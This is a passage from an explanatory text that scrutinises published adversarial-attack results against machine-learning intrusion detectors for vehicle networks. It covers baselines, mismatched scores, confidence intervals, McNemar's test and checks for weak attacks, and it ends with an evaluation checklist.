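The "before" figures probably cover each scenario's whole recording, including frames used to train the detectors. A 30% test share of RLOFFA would contain only about 3,180 malicious frames, fewer than the 4,590 that the decision tree missed. The misses before and after the attack therefore come from different sets of frames in every scenario except RLONA, where the sets are practically the same.

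### Success rates without a baseline

Every attack on the neural network in MECTA has a reported success rate of 1.0, but the network had already missed all 88 malicious frames before any were altered, because it labelled every frame in the scenario benign. Hossain and Moriano describe the result as a complete failure to detect manipulated frames, and their conclusion refers to attacks that fully compromise the network in some scenarios. The attacked test contained six frames, and the network missed all six, as it would have if they had been unaltered. Since it detected none of them before the attack, the conditional evasion rate is 0 / 0, which is undefined.

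The same problem is less obvious in RLOFFA. FGSM's success rate against the decision tree is 0.438, but the tree missed 4,590 of 10,605 frames (43.3%) before the attack, so an attack that did nothing could have had about the same success rate.

The two percentages alone don't prove that FGSM did nothing. The altered set has about 4,200 fewer frames, and depending on which were dropped, the tree's original miss rate on the rest could have been anywhere from 6% to 72%. The miss counts across several detectors are better evidence. Under FGSM, the decision tree, random forest and extra trees each miss exactly 1,791 fewer frames than before the attack, and XGBoost misses 1,794 fewer. The simplest explanation is that the discarded frames included about 1,791 that all these models missed, and that FGSM changed almost none of the labels on the others. The labels of individual frames would confirm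 or refute this inference.

In MSA, the decision tree appears to get better under attack. Under FGSM, its misses fall from 570 to 13 and its false alarms from 1,031 to 1,002. The discarded frames could account for the whole fall in misses, since there are about 2,380 of them and misses fell by only 557. The fall therefore doesn't show that altering the frames made them easier to detect.

PGD's results in RLONA are much stronger evidence of evasion. Nearly all the malicious frames were in the altered set, and the decision tree's misses rose from 273 to 14,433. Even if all 273 earlier misses stayed misses, 14,160 of the 14,922 frames detected before must have escaped detection, a conditional evasion rate of about 95%. So small changes to the data bytes can defeat this detector. But Hossain and Moriano don't claim that the altered frames still have their original effect on the car, and some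 of the 14,433 may have become harmless.

They also conclude that extra trees is the most robust of the five models, with success rates generally below 0.6. Under PGD at the larger limit, it missed 19% of the altered frames in MSA, compared with 45% to 53% for the other tree-based models, and 50% in RLONA, compared with 93% to 95%. It had no such advantage in RLOFFA, where it missed all but about 20 of the roughly 6,390 frames.

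### Scores that don't match the counts

MSA reports that the decision tree's Matthews coefficient falls from 0.962 to 0.860 under FGSM, although both kinds of error become less common. On a fixed test set, fewer errors of both kinds can only raise the coefficient of a detector that is better than chance. The table's counts under attack imply a coefficient of about 0.97.

The mismatch is far larger in RLONA. Under FGSM with the smaller limit, the decision tree has 273 misses and 2,025 false alarms, which implies a coefficient of about 0.93, but the published figure is 0.117. With 273 misses, the tree would have to flag about 73% of the benign frames to score that low, and the reported false alarms are only 0.6% of those frames.

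Hossain and Moriano explain part of this. They counted misses on a set of malicious frames and false alarms on a set of benign frames, but calculated the coefficient on a full test set containing both. Merging the two sets wouldn't be enough to cause the mismatch, because each detector labels every frame independently of the others. The full test set must therefore contain other frames, or frames altered in another way. They don't specify which in their published description, but their code is public, so someone could find out by running it.

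Until then, the two columns support opposite conclusions about the attack. The coefficient indicates that FGSM wiped out nearly all of the decision tree's performance in RLONA, while the counts suggest that it caused no additional misses.

For CSA, Hossain and Moriano report F1 instead of the Matthews coefficient, which they say is zero when there are no false negatives. That is mistaken, because in the random-data scenario the decision tree had no false negatives before the attack and a coefficient of 0.99. As Baygin and colleagues explain, the coefficient is undefined when the test set has no malicious inputs or when the detector gives every input the same label. Many programs print a zero in those cases. CSA has no altered malicious frames left, so an undefined coefficient is to be expected.

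F1 stays between 0.998 and 1.000 throughout that scenario, even where PGD raises the decision tree's false alarms from 99 to 440. The likely reason is that benign is the positive class. Before the attack, the neural network had 322 false alarms and a reported F1 of 0.999. Its counts give that value if benign is the positive class, but 0.972 if malicious is. After the attack, F1 for the malicious class would be zero at best, since there were no malicious frames to detect. Hossain and Moriano don't name the positive class, so this too is an inference, though it is hard to see what else would fit.

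### Sampling error

Once the counts are right, the next thing to ask is how far they would vary with a different sample of inputs. In the running example, the attack hid 310 of the 900 malicious files that the detector had caught. For those 900 files, 34.4% is exact. For other files from the same source, it is an estimate, with an approximate 95% interval of

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

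where p is the observed share and n the number of cases. This gives about 31% to 38%. If one attack succeeds on 34% of 900 files and another on 36% of a different 900, the sample is too small to rank them.

The formula is unreliable for small samples and for shares near 0 or 1. For the six misses out of six in MECTA, it gives an interval of zero width. The Clopper–Pearson, or exact, method starts the interval at the lowest true rate that could plausibly produce the result. If the true rate is p, six misses in a row have probability p⁶, which equals 2.5% when p is 0.54, so the interval runs from 54% to 100%. Even without the baseline problem, a success rate of 1.0 on six frames is compatible with an attack that fails almost half the time. The Wilson interval is another standard choice that is more reliable than the simple formula in small samples.

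The upper limit of about 3/n, used earlier for events that never occur in n independent cases, is called the rule of three. If the true rate were that high, the chance of seeing no events would be only about 5%. For 442 benign inputs with no false alarms, the rule gives a limit of 0.68%, and Fernández-Barrios and colleagues calculate an exact limit of 0.675%. They also give a case with two false alarms in 442 inputs, an observed rate of 0.45%. The upper limit for that case is 1.42%, so the data wouldn't support a claim that the false-alarm rate is below 1%.

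They treat both limits as hypothetical, because the detector's developers had made adjustments after looking at the test results. An interval is valid only if nobody tuned the detector or its threshold on the test data, and no formula can correct for such tuning.

To compare a detector's labels before and after an attack, an evaluator needs a test for paired data, since each file appears twice. McNemar's test uses only the files whose label changed. In the running example, 310 went from detected to missed and 10 from missed to detected. If the attack had no overall tendency to hide files, changes in the two directions would be about equally common, with 160 of each. The test statistic is

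$$\frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c} = \frac{(310 - 10)^2}{320} = 281,$$

where b and c are the two numbers of changed labels. A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so luck can't explain this result. With 8 changes in one direction and 2 in the other, the statistic would be 3.6, and the evidence would be inconclusive. (An exact version of the test is better for counts this small, and it agrees.)

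A reader who has only the two confusion matrices knows b − c but not b + c, though they can still put an upper limit on b + c. In the running example, at most 400 files could have become misses and at most 100 could have become detections, so b + c is at most 500 and the statistic is at least 180. The rise in misses is therefore beyond doubt even without the transition table. The same pairing gives an interval of about 27 to 33 percentage points for the size of the rise.

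All of these calculations assume that the inputs are independent, but in security data they often aren't. Malware files come in families, and the malicious texts in CASCADE's test set came largely from a few templates. Suppose the 900 files consist of 30 families of 30, and outcomes within a family have a correlation of 0.2. The standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + 29 × 0.2, or 6.8. The 900 files then provide about as much information as 132 independent ones, and the interval widens from 31–38% to 26–43%.

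The vehicle data are probably worse. RLONA has 15,190 malicious frames, but the whole ROAD collection has only 33 recordings of attacks, and frames from the same attack are likely to be very similar. An interval based on the number of frames would be less than one percentage point wide, but it would be almost no guide to the miss rate for another car or recording. Baygin and colleagues recommend resampling whole groups in such cases. Here that would mean repeatedly drawing complete recordings at random and recalculating the miss rate each time. With very few recordings in a scenario, even this gives only a rough estimate.

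### When the attack was too weak

These intervals cannot correct for a badly executed attack. A successful attack shows that the detector has a weakness, but an attack may fail either because the detector is robust or because the attacker missed changes that would have worked. A low success rate is therefore only a lower limit on what a better attacker could achieve.

*Evaluating the Evaluators*, a short 2025 paper by Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, compares 102 attacks on nine image classifiers, giving every attack the same number of queries. For each classifier, it records the best result that any attack achieved at each limit on the size of the changes to the images. It then scores each attack by how close it came to those best results across all the limits, with 100% for matching them at every limit.

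Only a few attacks did consistently well. The same attack could also perform very differently depending on who programmed it. On a set of small images, APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, scored 90.9% when taken from one software library and 26% when taken from another, ART. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details such as the number of restarts and the quantity the attack tries to maximise. *AttackBench* (2024), the longer paper on the same benchmark, reports faults that kept many attacks from finding better solutions or from running at all. An evaluator who used the weaker version of APGD could report in good faith that a fragile classifier was robust.

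Hossain and Moriano also used ART. The benchmark's result is for a different attack and for images, so it doesn't show that anything was wrong with their results. But their tables contain warning signs. Against the decision tree, FGSM produced the same number of misses at both limits in every scenario, although a limit of 5 allows five times as much change to each byte as a limit of 1. In RLONA, the number was also the same with no attack. Someone who tested only FGSM would have reported a miss rate of 1.8% and called the detector robust, even though PGD could raise that rate to 95%.

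In MSA, switching from FGSM to PGD at the larger limit added 6,677 misses for the decision tree but only four for the neural network. This is surprising because the attacks were designed on a neural network and would be expected to work best against one. The decision tree may react to almost any small change in the bytes, and PGD's random starting point may have caused most of the added misses. If so, random changes of the same size would have worked nearly as well, and an attack that made better use of the neural network's weaknesses might have hidden many more frames from it. The study didn't test random changes, so its tables can't confirm or rule out this explanation. Even so, these results make the low success rates against the neural network poor evidence that it is hard to fool.

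Besides using the strength curve and the random control described earlier, an evaluator can check for a weak attack in other ways. With no limit on the changes, the success rate should approach 100%. An attacker who knows the detector should succeed at least as often as one who prepared the changes on a substitute detector. The attack should also work on an undefended detector that others have already broken.

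### Checklist

A claim that can't pass one of these checks for lack of information is unverified, which isn't the same as false.

1. Find the number of malicious and benign inputs in each test set, and how many of each the attacker altered.
2. Find out which class is positive, and whether the scores are averages over classes, datasets or repeated tests.
3. Rebuild the confusion matrix before and after the attack, and see whether the other published scores agree with it.
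4. Compare the misses after the attack with the misses before it, on the same inputs and at the same threshold.
5. If the false alarms changed, find out what changed besides the malicious inputs.
6. Look for a test that the altered inputs still do harm.
7. Put an interval around the success rate, and count families, templates or recordings instead of single inputs if the inputs are related.
8. If the attack mostly failed, look for evidence that it was a strong one.
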